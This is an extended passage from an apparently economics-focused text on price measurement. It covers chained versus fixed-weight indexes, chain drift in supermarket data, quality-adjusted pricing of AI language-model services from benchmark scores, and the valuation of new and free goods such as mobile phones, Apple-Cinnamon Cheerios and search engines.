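BEA had tried to limit the distortion by moving the base year forward every five years. This made recent growth figures more sensible, but it lowered the weight of computers in earlier decades, when they were expensive, and each move changed the growth rates for past years. Moving from 1990 to 1995 prices would have lowered measured growth in 1998 by two percentage points. A late base year can also understate growth. Jones (2002) reports in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* that American manufacturing grew 1.7 percent a year between 1977 and 1987 at 1987 prices, compared with 2.7 percent using chained indexes.

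Fixed base years also distorted price indexes. In *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (1987), for example, Gordon found that the official deflator for office, computing and accounting machinery rose 157 percent between 1957 and 1971, although computers became cheaper and the prices of the other machines rose only 8 percent.

A deflator can rise even when no price does. Suppose typewriters cost the same in 1957, 1971 and the base year, 1982, while computers cost ten times their 1982 price in 1957 and five times in 1971. In 1957 firms buy only typewriters, so the deflator is 1. In 1971 they spend 50 on typewriters and 50 on computers. At 1982 prices these purchases are worth 50 and 10, so the deflator is 100/60, or 1.67. It rises 67 percent because firms shift half their spending to computers, which still cost five times their 1982 price. Gordon recommended a chained index for any total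 that includes computers.

In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began to use chained Fisher indexes for all its totals. This method puts growth in 1998 at just under 4 percent, and the growth rate no longer depends on the choice of base year.

The change offset much of the growth that hedonic prices would otherwise have added. Landefeld and Grimm report that it lowered growth in the expansion from 1991 to 1995 by half a percentage point a year, and that falling computer prices accounted for about three-fifths of the reduction. They also estimate that quality improvements in personal computers added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth in the late 1990s. The accounts probably understated growth in other parts of the economy, because BEA still measured about a fifth of GDP by production costs or by labour and other inputs, and these methods hardly register improvements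 in productivity.

### Computers and oranges

Jones explains the difference between the two methods with a hypothetical economy that makes only computers and oranges. People always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows 10 percent a year, orange output stays the same, and computers become steadily cheaper relative to oranges.

With fixed weights, total output grows 5 percent in the first year, the average of 10 percent for computers and 0 for oranges. Computers' share of the total then rises each year, because the calculation still values them at their original price. Growth therefore speeds up towards 10 percent, even though half of all spending still goes to oranges. Chaining resets the weights to one half every year, so growth stays at about 5 percent, or 4.9 percent by the exact Fisher formula.

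The drawback of this improvement is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. Suppose statisticians set real GDP at 100 in the first year, made up of 50 of computers and 50 of oranges, and then apply the right growth rate to each series. After ten years, computers are at 130 and oranges at 50, for a sum of 180, but chained GDP is only 161.

| Years after the start | Growth with fixed weights | Growth with chaining | Real computer output as a share of chained real GDP |
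|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 4.9% | 81% |
| 25 | 9.2% | 4.9% | 165% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 4.9% | 542% |

The true share of computers, measured by spending, is one half throughout, but after about fifteen years real computer output exceeds real GDP. The last column is therefore not a share. Each series is an index of growth since the first year, scaled to match spending in that year, and "chained dollars" are not an actual unit.

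Whelan wrote his guide because economists kept making this mistake with real data. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy appear to have grown 2.1 percent a year between 1996 and 1998, when it actually grew 3.2 percent. Computers then appear to have contributed 1.7 percentage points to growth instead of 0.6. Information-processing equipment appears to have risen from 7 percent of real equipment investment in 1970 to 50 percent in 1998, while its share of the money spent rose only from 22 to 34 percent.

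Ratios between two chained totals can mislead in the same way. Dividing real investment by the real capital stock suggests that the average rate at which American capital wears out rose from 4 percent in 1960 to over 8 percent in 1997. Weighting the rates for individual assets by their money value gives a smaller rise, from 5.8 to 7.0 percent.

Whelan advises using shares of current-dollar GDP for questions about where resources go. For questions about growth, BEA publishes each category's contribution, and these contributions add up to total GDP growth. Neither method restores a fixed unit for comparing the computers of 1970 with the whole economy of 1998.

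### Supermarket sales and chain drift

Computer prices fell fairly steadily, which is the kind of change that chaining handles well, whereas supermarket prices go up and down. Checkout scanners now record the price and quantity of every item sold, so statisticians can in principle use Fisher or Törnqvist formulas with current weights, and they can use hedonic methods on a much larger scale.

Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, did both. For food, they had only abbreviated text descriptions of the products, so they trained neural networks to predict prices from the text. Their hedonic Törnqvist indexes showed inflation 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year lower than a traditional Laspeyres index across food, electronics, clothing and other goods.

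They grouped the sales by quarter. Updating the weights every week can produce large errors. Suppose a shop sells detergent and milk and halves the price of detergent for one week. Customers stock up on detergent, buy very little of it the week after, and then return to their usual habits.

| Week | Detergent price | Detergent bought | Milk price | Milk bought | Chained Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
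| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 2 (sale) | 1 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |

Week 4 is identical to week 1, but the index is nearly 10 percent lower. The formula weights the price fall by an average of normal and very heavy purchases, but weights the later rise by an average of very heavy purchases and almost none, so the rise counts for less than the fall. If customers had gone straight back to buying 10 units in week 3, the fall and rise would have cancelled exactly. If the shop repeated this four-week cycle for a year, the index would drop by 73 percent with no lasting change in any price.

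This is chain drift, the error Keynes anticipated with his example of a war. Stockpiling causes it here, because what people buy this week depends on last week's prices as well as this week's. More frequent updating makes it worse, because it brings more of these temporary swings into the chain.

Statisticians counter chain drift with multilateral methods, which they borrowed from comparisons between countries. These methods compare many periods at once instead of only neighbouring ones. The best known is GEKS, named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. To compare week 1 with week 4, a statistician takes every week in the data, including weeks 1 and 4, and multiplies the Fisher index from week 1 to that week by the Fisher index from that week to week 4. The statistician then takes the geometric mean of the products.

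In the example, all these routes give exactly 1, so the drift between weeks 1 and 4 disappears. But although prices in week 3 are the same as in week 1, the method still puts week 3 at 0.975 because one of the routes passes through the sale.

A bigger difficulty is that each new week of data changes the comparisons between all the earlier weeks, and statistical offices do not want to keep revising published inflation figures. So they apply the method to a moving window, often of one or two years, and attach the latest change to the existing series. This is still chaining, but with longer links, so some drift can return. Two distant periods may also have few products in common. In the electronics, clothing and household goods that Ehrlich and colleagues studied, between 4.5 and 13.5 percent of items entered or left the market each quarter.

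### Comparing the two ends of a chain

Even a chain without drift may not give a clear comparison between its first year and its last, although each link has a good theoretical case. Durán and Licandro (2022), in *Is the output growth rate in NIPA a welfare measure?*, model an economy whose households care about consumption now and in the future. Statisticians cannot observe future consumption, but they can observe the investment that makes it possible. The households' long-term plans therefore imply a ranking of the possible combinations of consumption and investment today.

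Durán and Licandro then ask how much income households would need at today's prices to be as well off, by today's preferences, as they would be with the next moment's income and prices. The percentage increase in income equals the growth of a continuously chained index, which annual Fisher indexes approximate closely. Chained GDP growth therefore measures improvement in welfare, but only for what markets can value and with households weighted by income.

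But this ranking changes as capital accumulates and technology improves, so each link in the chain uses a different ranking. Thirty years of growth is the product of many gains, each judged by the preferences of its own time, so people at the beginning or the end might not agree with the total.

Crawford and Neary describe a similar trade-off in their work on cars. A fixed-base index makes clear what is being compared with what, while a chained index gives up that clarity so that products and features can change. Whelan's 37.4 percent is clearly defined as the rate at which the value of output would have grown in 1998 if 1970 prices had still applied, but those prices were long out of date. Chaining uses prices that people faced at the time. Over a long period, though, it measures the gain by a single standard only if tastes are homothetic and unchanging. Otherwise, the final figure can depend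 on how spending shares moved between the first and last years, even if those two years stay the same.

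## The price of AI services

Companies that develop language models sell access to them by the token, a fragment of a word. Customers pay a posted price per million tokens for the text their software sends to the model and the text the model returns. Tokens are easy to count, but they are a poor unit of service, as a day on the ward was for hospitals, because a good model may need only a few thousand tokens for a job that a weak one could not do with any number. Quality is also harder to measure than it was for computers, because researchers have to estimate a model's capability from its test scores.

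*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses such scores to build a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models that write text and code. Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model index of these prices fell 7 percent a year, while Zhu's hedonic index, which holds capability constant, fell about 40 percent a year. As changes in the logarithm of price, which can be added and subtracted, these annual declines are 0.07 and 0.51. The hedonic estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89.

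### From test scores to a price index

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which developers and researchers test models. No benchmark covers every model, and old ones lose their use once most models get nearly everything right. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 782 models, using a method from educational testing:

logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error

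The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method can compare models with scores on different benchmarks as long as some models have scores on both. Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, have scores for both older and newer models and keep the scale comparable across generations.

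The price index then comes from a hedonic regression like those for computers, with capability as the only characteristic:

log(price) = a + β × capability + month effect

Zhu estimated it over 13 months at a time and chained the results. Because the regression includes an effect for every month, each monthly change in the index splits exactly into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

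The price term added 0.07 a year to the index. The average model on sale became slightly more expensive because the selection of models changed, even though individual models became slightly cheaper. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations in eighteen months, or 0.97 a year. In a typical 13-month window, one more standard deviation of capability was associated with a log price 0.56 higher, which would make the gain worth about 0.55 a year. Valuing each month's gain at the β of its own window gives 0.58. The index therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, and the whole decline came from better models.

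### When new models arrive

AI developers seldom cut the price of a model they already sell. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, or a small one that is nearly as good and much cheaper. The hedonic index therefore falls in steps. February and September 2025 together account for half of its total decline.

In September the index fell by 0.23, while models already on sale raised it by 0.001. When Zhu left out that month's new releases, the fall disappeared. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5 nano accounted for 43 percent of the fall. In February DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, made the largest contribution to the change in the index. A matched-model index leaves out a model until its second month on sale, so it misses the price changes that come with new releases, just as linking missed the saving when households changed from gas to electric light.

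The index was flat between January and July 2026, so the rate of 0.51 combines a year in which the index fell with a half-year in which it didn't, and is no guide to 2027.

The first version of the paper also included August 2026 and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. But Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived pages. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing from the August data. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median price did not change. The extra fall came from the change of source, and Zhu removed it by ending the series in July.

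### Rankings and distances

A harder problem with the capability scale is that benchmark questions can leak into models' training text, and a model that has seen the answers will score above its true ability. Zhu checked for this by comparing models of equal overall capability from different release years. Their scores differed systematically by year on six of the nine anchors that this method could test. Leaked questions would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

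Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the measured fall in price changed a lot. The size of that change depends on how the calculation treats error in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of error in capability | Annual log fall, all ten anchors | Annual log fall, without the six |
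|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (Zhu's main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The main method draws twenty possible values for each model's capability from within its margin of error and combines the results. The draws add noise unrelated to price, which weakens the measured link between price and capability. Regression calibration instead moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data. Dropping the six benchmarks clearly slows the decline under the second and third treatments, but under the first the difference is small enough to be chance.

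A sound ranking of models by capability can still give an unsound price index. For example, suppose a basic model with a capability of 1 costs $1 and an advanced model with a capability of 2 costs $2, so one more point of capability doubles the price. A new model with a capability of 3 is then released, also at $2. By the old pattern it should have cost $4, so the price of capability has halved.

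Suppose that, without the suspect benchmarks, the three models score 1, 3 and 4. Their order is unchanged, and the new model is still one point better than the advanced one. But it now takes two points to double the price, so by the old pattern the new model should have cost $2.83, and the price of capability has fallen by only 29 percent. Zhu's data changed in the same way. When estimates were treated as exact, the models' average gain in capability barely changed, but the price difference associated with each standard deviation fell by half.

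The scale had passed several other checks. It agreed well with the order in which developers released the models, with people's preferences in blind comparisons and with another published capability index. All of these checks compared rankings, and Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure would have passed them. A ranking is enough for a buyer who wants the best model, but a price index multiplies distances on the scale by amounts of money, and a correlation between rankings contains no information about those distances.

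The exercise shows how much the estimate depends on the dropped benchmarks, but it cannot prove that they were contaminated, because Zhu's own audit was the basis for dropping them. Even the lowest estimate, 0.34 a year, is nearly five times the matched-model rate, but its interval includes zero. There is fairly good evidence that matched models miss part of the price fall, but the evidence on the size of that part is still poor.

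### Following the cheapest model

Most other estimates of how fast AI prices fall are much higher. The research group Epoch AI picked a score on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted a trend to those prices. In March 2023 GPT-4 got 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 got 53 percent and cost 12 cents. The fitted price of GPT-4's performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and many scores, the rates of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

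In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the price per token times the number of tokens used. For the models offering the best value, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models into market tiers and found slower declines, with token prices taking 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The OECD reports that its price index for language models, which adjusts for quality using a weighted average of benchmark scores, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

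| Source | What it follows | Annual price fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models on sale, at constant capability | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 across methods) |
| Du | Price per token in two market tiers | 1.6 and 1.9 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted price of language models | about 2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score on a whole benchmark | 5 to 10 |
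| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token above a given score | 9 to 900 |

Part of the gap comes from what each method averages. Suppose a basic model costs $1 and an advanced one costs $4, and then a rival as good as the advanced model launches at 40 cents. A matched-model index stays level because no existing price has changed, although the lowest price of advanced performance has fallen by 90 percent. A hedonic regression that gives all three listings equal weight shows a fall of 48 percent, because it still counts the $4 model, which few people would keep buying.

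Zhu lacked sales data and so weighted all listings equally. Usage figures from one marketplace in 2025 were available for 56 models, and weighting those models by use increased the measured annual fall in their prices from about 7-fold to about 22-fold. Both figures are far above Zhu's headline rate, which suggests that prices fell much faster among the models on that marketplace than across the whole range on sale.

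But following the cheapest model does not always show a rapid fall in price. In Zhu's data, the lowest price of a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year, and the lowest price above the cutoff for the top quarter fell 2.3-fold. The choice of starting point probably explains much of the remaining difference between the estimates. Epoch AI begins each series when a model first beats every earlier score. At that moment only one model can reach that score, and it usually sells at the scarcity price that Marshall described. Gundlach and colleagues also found faster declines at higher levels of performance, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores on the science questions and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

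The threshold figures are therefore good evidence of how fast a new capability becomes cheap. They are less suitable as a deflator, which has to cover everything people buy, including capabilities that became cheap long ago.

Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, so a job can cost more even when each token costs less. Epoch AI excluded these models for that reason. Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens, which they give as one reason their figures are lower. They also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A firm that always used the best model therefore paid more, even though the price of any fixed level of performance fell.

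Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but could not establish any quality-adjusted fall. Two versions of the index rose, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and a third fell by 0.48, but all the intervals included zero. The main obstacle was that the testing company Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The result does not contradict the estimate by Epoch AI's Emberson and Roodman that the cost of a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models they used.

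### An economy inside the economy

The choice of deflator matters most for calculating output. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine all the data centres and AI laboratories in the United States on an island. The island imports electricity and labour from the human economy and exports AI services to it. Its "AI GDP" is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it imports.

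They use data centres' electricity consumption to work out how many hours each type of AI chip ran, then multiply those hours by the chip's rental price. The result is $219 billion of computing in 2025. For lack of data, they assume that half of it went on training and research, and half on inference, which means running finished models for users. They count training as investment, as the ordinary national accounts do with research. They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing, to allow for the return on the models themselves.

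| Part of AI GDP in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Total | 250.7 |

This total was 2.4 times the 2024 figure and about equal to the revenue of American passenger airlines. To convert it into real output, Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price in each tier of capability on a marketplace for models. The price per token falls 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But answers to benchmark questions become 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer falls 94 percent, or about 16-fold. For training, they treat each unit of computing as worth three times as much every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods.

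With these deflators, real AI GDP grew about 2,600 percent in 2024 and again in 2025, or 27-fold each year. Spending growth accounts for a factor of 2.4 and the deflators for the remaining factor of 11, so the growth figure mainly measures how much cheaper a given level of benchmark performance became.

A figure in chained dollars cannot show how large a sector is, as Whelan warned about computers. In 2023 dollars, for example, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, roughly the size of the entire American economy.

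Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the improvement in quality. Replacing their deflator for AI services with Zhu's gives a rough check. By their method, real output of AI services grew about 39-fold in 2025. It would have grown about fourfold with prices falling 40 percent a year, and about 2.6-fold with matched models. Fourfold growth in a year is still extraordinary, so their main point holds, but their figure of more than 2,000 percent depends on the cheapest model in each tier being the right one to follow.

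### What buyers gained

Suppose their deflator is right. AI services were worth $68 billion in 2024 by their estimate, and the same services would have cost about $4 billion a year later, so buyers gained at least $64 billion. The AI services of 2025 would have cost $2.6 trillion at 2024 prices, about $2.5 trillion more than they did. If buyers' wants stayed the same, they gained at most about $2.5 trillion.

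The upper limit is nearly forty times the lower one, for the same reason that the two growth figures in the food-and-computers example were so far apart. The upper limit would be the true gain only if every additional answer had been worth the old price to the person who asked for it. Most people asked for those answers only after the price had collapsed, so most of the answers were probably worth far less.

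The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly objected to Korinek and McKelvey that quality adjustment tracks what producers make, while extra speed and power may matter less and less to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey largely accept this, noting that people often use a powerful model for a simple job and that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. As an upper bound, they calculate that the quality improvement would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services. A review of their work, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, recommends reading the growth rates as a signal of productive capacity and publishing them with uncertainty bands.

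Even the lower limit of $64 billion assumes that a cheap model with the same score is as useful as the expensive one it replaces. Developers have good reason to raise scores, and Epoch AI warns that they may train on benchmark data by accident or use what they know of a benchmark to guide training. The second practice seems to have become more common since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. The models may still be worth a great deal to their users, but the index does not measure that value.

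### What statistical agencies plan

Coyle and Poquiz (2025) explain in *Making AI Count* that the international rules for national accounts now list AI as a distinct type of software, starting with the 2025 edition. They found that statistical agencies were still not collecting data on which AI services firms buy. Surveys typically asked whether a firm used AI, but not how much it spent on it. Much AI also reaches people inside search engines and office programs, where it should count as an improvement in those products.

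Firms buy many AI services to produce other things, and these purchases cancel out when statisticians add up GDP. A wrong deflator for AI can therefore misstate the output of the AI industry and of its customers while barely changing the total. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) want agencies to start work now on satellite accounts, which are supplementary tables that do not change the main GDP figure.

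Zhu reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics still tracks consumer software prices using matched models, without hedonic adjustment. Its staff have tried hedonic models for cloud computing, but only as an exploration. Makridis and Brynjolfsson have proposed experimental software indexes that use benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Zhu thinks this is feasible if an agency publishes the range of results from different treatments of error and tests the distances on its capability scale as well as the rankings. The agency would also have to decide whose scores to accept. Developers themselves reported 26 percent of the scores in Zhu's data and 40 percent of those on the ten anchors, so accepting such scores would let sellers' own test results affect how fast their industry appears to grow.

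## New goods: cereals, mobile phones and free apps

Statisticians can compare a new language model with an older one, but mobile phone service had no earlier version, and so no earlier price, when it went on sale in the United States in 1983. A matched-model index misses what people gain when such a product arrives. Economists call this error new goods bias.

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed a way to fill in the missing price. People buy none of a product before it exists, and they would also buy none if its price were high enough. For a household, then, a product that does not exist is equivalent to one on sale at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody buys it. Statisticians can enter that price, with a quantity of zero, into an ordinary index formula.

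Suppose people spend all their money on 100 units of food at a price of 1. Phone calls then go on sale, also at 1, and people buy 90 units of food and 10 of calls. The price of food has not changed, so a matched-model index stays level. But suppose the reservation price of calls was 2. The old basket contains no calls and still costs 100, so the Laspeyres price index is 1. The new basket costs 100 now and would have cost 110 before, so the Paasche index is 0.91. The Fisher index is 0.95, so the cost of living has fallen by about 5 percent.

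With a reservation price of 10, the Fisher index would be 0.73, and with an infinite one it would be zero. A statistician would observe the same data in all three cases.

Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2017), in *The Digital Economy, New Products and Consumer Welfare*, derive a rule of thumb that the bias is half the new product's share of spending times the percentage gap between its reservation price and its current price. In the first example, the bias is half of 10 percent times 100 percent, or 5 percent. Products that disappear also need a reservation price, in the later period, and they push the index up.

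### Half of spending, divided by the elasticity

A demand curve shows how much of a product people buy at each price, and the quantity falls to zero at the reservation price. Estimating the whole curve takes a lot of data, so Hausman recommends a shortcut that needs only current spending on the product and its price elasticity. The elasticity, α, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1 percent.

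Suppose people buy a quantity q at a price p. A price rise of one dollar then cuts purchases by αq/p. If purchases keep falling at that rate, they reach zero once the price has risen by p/α. Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid for each unit and what they did pay, which economists call consumer surplus. On a graph, this is a triangle with width q and height p/α:

gain = ½ × q × p/α = ½ × spending / elasticity

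At the end of 1996, more than 40 million Americans had mobile phones and together spent about $24 billion a year on service, according to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*. The formula gives them a gain of $6 billion a year if the elasticity was 2, and $24 billion a year if it was 0.5.

Hausman regards the triangle as a lower bound, because most demand curves flatten as the price falls and so lie above the straight line. His own estimates for mobile phones are much higher, at over $50 billion a year in 1994 and $111 billion in 1999. Even with 1996 spending, the triangle reaches $50 billion only if the elasticity is 0.24, meaning that a 10 percent price rise would cut purchases by 2.4 percent. If customers were more sensitive to price than that, the rest of the gain depends on the curve's shape at prices well above those they paid.

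The US consumer price index left out mobile phones until 1998. Hausman (1999), in *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, estimated how much this distorted the official index of telecommunications prices, which rose about 1 percent a year from 1988. In an early version of the paper, an index that included mobile phones fell 1.28 percent a year, which implied that the official rate was 2.3 percentage points too high. The published version lowered the estimated bias to between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

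### Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios

*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman 1996) studies Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal whose benefits to buyers are much less obvious than those of mobile phones. General Mills launched it in 1989, when it already sold plain Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios. If even this cereal brought buyers a sizeable gain, price indexes were probably missing similar gains throughout the supermarket.

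Hausman had 137 weeks of checkout data from supermarkets in seven American cities. He estimated demand in three stages: how much cereal people buy in total, how they divide it among adult, children's and family cereals, and which of nine brands they pick within the family group. In the last stage, he let the data determine how closely each brand substituted for each of the others.

The cereal sold for an average of $3.48 a pound, and Hausman estimated its reservation price at $7.14. That made the gain to American consumers $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents a person. No shop in the data had charged anything close to $7.14. When he drew a straight line from the current price instead of following his estimated curve, the reservation price dropped to between $5.55 and $5.94.

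About a quarter of all cereal sales came from brands less than ten years old. Assuming those brands were like the one he studied, Hausman concluded that the price index for cereal was too high by about 25 percent. That estimate looks roughly twice as large as it should be. He multiplied the new brands' share of spending by the whole gap between the reservation price and the actual price, but buyers gain only about half of that gap. The rule of thumb from Diewert and colleagues gives a bias of about 12 percent. Hausman's sales data also imply that buyers gained roughly half of what they spent on the cereal.

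Hausman then allowed for the effect on the prices of older brands. If General Mills raises the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios, some of the customers it loses will now switch to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, so the company keeps their money. It can therefore charge more for its existing cereals. Hausman estimated that these higher prices would cancel about 15 percent of the gain, leaving $66.8 million a year.

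Timothy Bresnahan, who co-edited the book containing Hausman's study, questioned both steps in a comment published with it. To estimate an elasticity, a researcher needs price changes that are unrelated to changes in demand. Hausman found them by looking at prices in other cities. He reasoned that if a cereal becomes more expensive in Boston and Chicago at the same time, the cause is probably a cost increase common to both cities.

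Bresnahan replied that demand can also rise everywhere at once, for instance after a national advertising campaign. If shops then raise prices while customers buy more, the regression underestimates customers' sensitivity to price and therefore overestimates the reservation price and the gain.

He also objected that Hausman had kept rivals' prices fixed. A company like Kellogg would normally respond to a new competitor by cutting its prices, which would add to consumers' gain. The prices of General Mills's own brands could rise or fall, though for a firm with two products and straight-line demand they would not change. The first objection suggests that Hausman's figure is too high, and the second that it may be too low.

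Hausman later answered with an argument that does not depend on cereal data. With straight-line demand, a firm makes the most profit by setting its price p/α above the cost of producing one more unit. Its profit before launch costs is then q × p/α, twice the consumers' triangle. Firms launch a product only if they expect this profit to cover the launch costs, so the expected gain to consumers is at least half of those costs. Advertising and promoting a new cereal cost $20 million to $40 million in the first year alone.

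This is a good reason to believe that new brands are worth something to buyers, but it is not nearly enough to establish a gain of $78 million a year. It also doesn't answer Bresnahan's point about advertising. Hausman concedes that much of a new brand's profit may come at the expense of rivals, so society as a whole may not benefit.

The formula also counts low sensitivity to price as a benefit, whatever its cause. A firm rewarded for raising measured consumer surplus could raise it with advertising that makes customers less willing to switch.

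### Demand at prices nobody has paid

Crawford and Neary's formula for new car features has the same form as one that the economist Robert Feenstra proposed for new products in 1994. Nobody has to estimate a reservation price to use it. With σ, the readiness to substitute, the same at all prices, demand never quite reaches zero, so the reservation price is infinite. But if σ is greater than 1, purchases shrink so fast as the price rises that the total gain is still finite. When no old products disappear, the formula becomes

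price index = matched-model index × (share of spending on old products)^(1/(σ − 1))

Suppose new products take 10 percent of spending, leaving old products a share of 0.9. The table shows the result for three values of σ. The last column uses the straight-line approximation, which *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2019) adapts to the same tastes.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in price index, Feenstra | Gain in real income, Feenstra | Gain in real income, straight line |
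|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 11 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

A high σ means the new products are close substitutes for the old ones, so people gain little from having them. But for the same σ, Feenstra's gain is at least twice the straight-line gain. The two demand curves have the same slope at the current price and differ only at higher prices, which nobody has paid.

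The gap can be even wider with real data. Diewert and Feenstra studied sales of frozen juice in one grocery shop and found that Feenstra's method gave more than five times the gain they got from a more flexible model of tastes. The shape of the curve explains only part of this difference. Demand for the new juices was also at least twice as elastic in the flexible model, because it allows some juices to be closer substitutes than others.

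Hausman found a threefold gap when he tried the constant-elasticity method on Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. He objected that the method treats Shredded Wheat as just as close a substitute for them as Honey-Nut Cheerios. Diewert and colleagues also think the method probably overstates gains. But statistical offices could realistically use it, while the flexible model has too many unknowns for most datasets.

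In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) himself used a constant-elasticity demand curve to value voice mail. Using prices and subscriptions from eighteen states between 1991 and 1994, he estimated an elasticity of 1.61 and a gain of $1.27 billion in 1994. On such a curve, leaving aside the small effect of income, the gain equals spending divided by the elasticity minus one, so it grows without limit as the elasticity falls toward 1.

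Hausman's standard error for the elasticity was 0.52. The same spending would imply a gain of about $9 billion if the true elasticity was one standard error lower, and about $0.7 billion if it was one standard error higher. A straight-line demand curve from the same point would give about $0.24 billion. The highest monthly price in the data was $11, so the data cannot show which curve is right at $50.

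Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026), in *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, use Feenstra's reasoning to measure improvements that prices do not show. Between 2007 and 2017, Greek yogurt improved in ways its price did not reflect, and other yogurts lost almost 50 percentage points of market share to it. If statisticians have the right price for the other yogurts, they can use this loss of share to calculate how much better value yogurt as a whole became. With a σ of 3, for example, if the other yogurts' share halves while their price stays the same, the price index for all yogurt has fallen by 29 percent. The method assumes that tastes stayed the same, because a fashion for Greek yogurt would produce the same data.

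Argente and colleagues applied the method to about 200 categories of American consumption. They found that a close approximation to the official index understated inflation by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year between 1959 and 2019, whereas the Boskin Commission had concluded that the official index overstated it. They argue that agencies miss some new products or put them in the wrong categories, which gives some categories too much weight and others too little. Correcting prices for quality can make the overall index less accurate if these weights stay wrong.

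The result depends on their choice of categories in which such errors should cancel out. They chose the ones where spending shares fell when relative prices rose, a pattern that is plausible but indirect evidence that the prices were right. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that every correction for new goods makes an index more accurate.

### Services with no price

Neither formula works for a free service, because both depend on spending. One uses half the spending on the new product, which is zero whatever the elasticity, and the other uses the share of spending that the product takes from older ones, which is also zero.

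Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have therefore asked people how much they would accept to give up a service. In such a choice experiment, a participant might choose between keeping all search engines for a year and giving them up for a stated sum. By offering different sums to different people, researchers can find the amount at which half of them would take the money. Brynjolfsson's team calls its broader measure GDP-B, which adds the benefits that people get from goods and services, including free ones, to the spending that GDP records.

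The median answer for search engines was $17,530 a year. Reinsdorf and Schreyer (2017), in *Measuring Consumer Inflation in a Digital Economy*, multiply this by the number of adult internet users in the United States and get almost $3.8 trillion, or 30 percent of all consumer spending. In 2006 the economist Hal Varian valued Google's search engine at $120 billion, based on the time it saved people. In an earlier study that also used the value of time, Brynjolfsson and Oh estimated that free internet services added only about $25 billion a year to Americans' welfare between 2002 and 2011.

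One reason to distrust the higher figure is that the payments were imaginary. Participants gave up no money by turning them down, and they had little reason to think hard about how they would manage without search engines they were not actually going to lose.

Asking what people would accept to give up a service also tends to produce higher values than asking what they would pay for it. People's means limit what they can pay but not what they can demand. The two questions also start from different standards of living, the first with the service and the second without it. As with Konüs's cost-of-living index, the answer depends on which one is the reference point.

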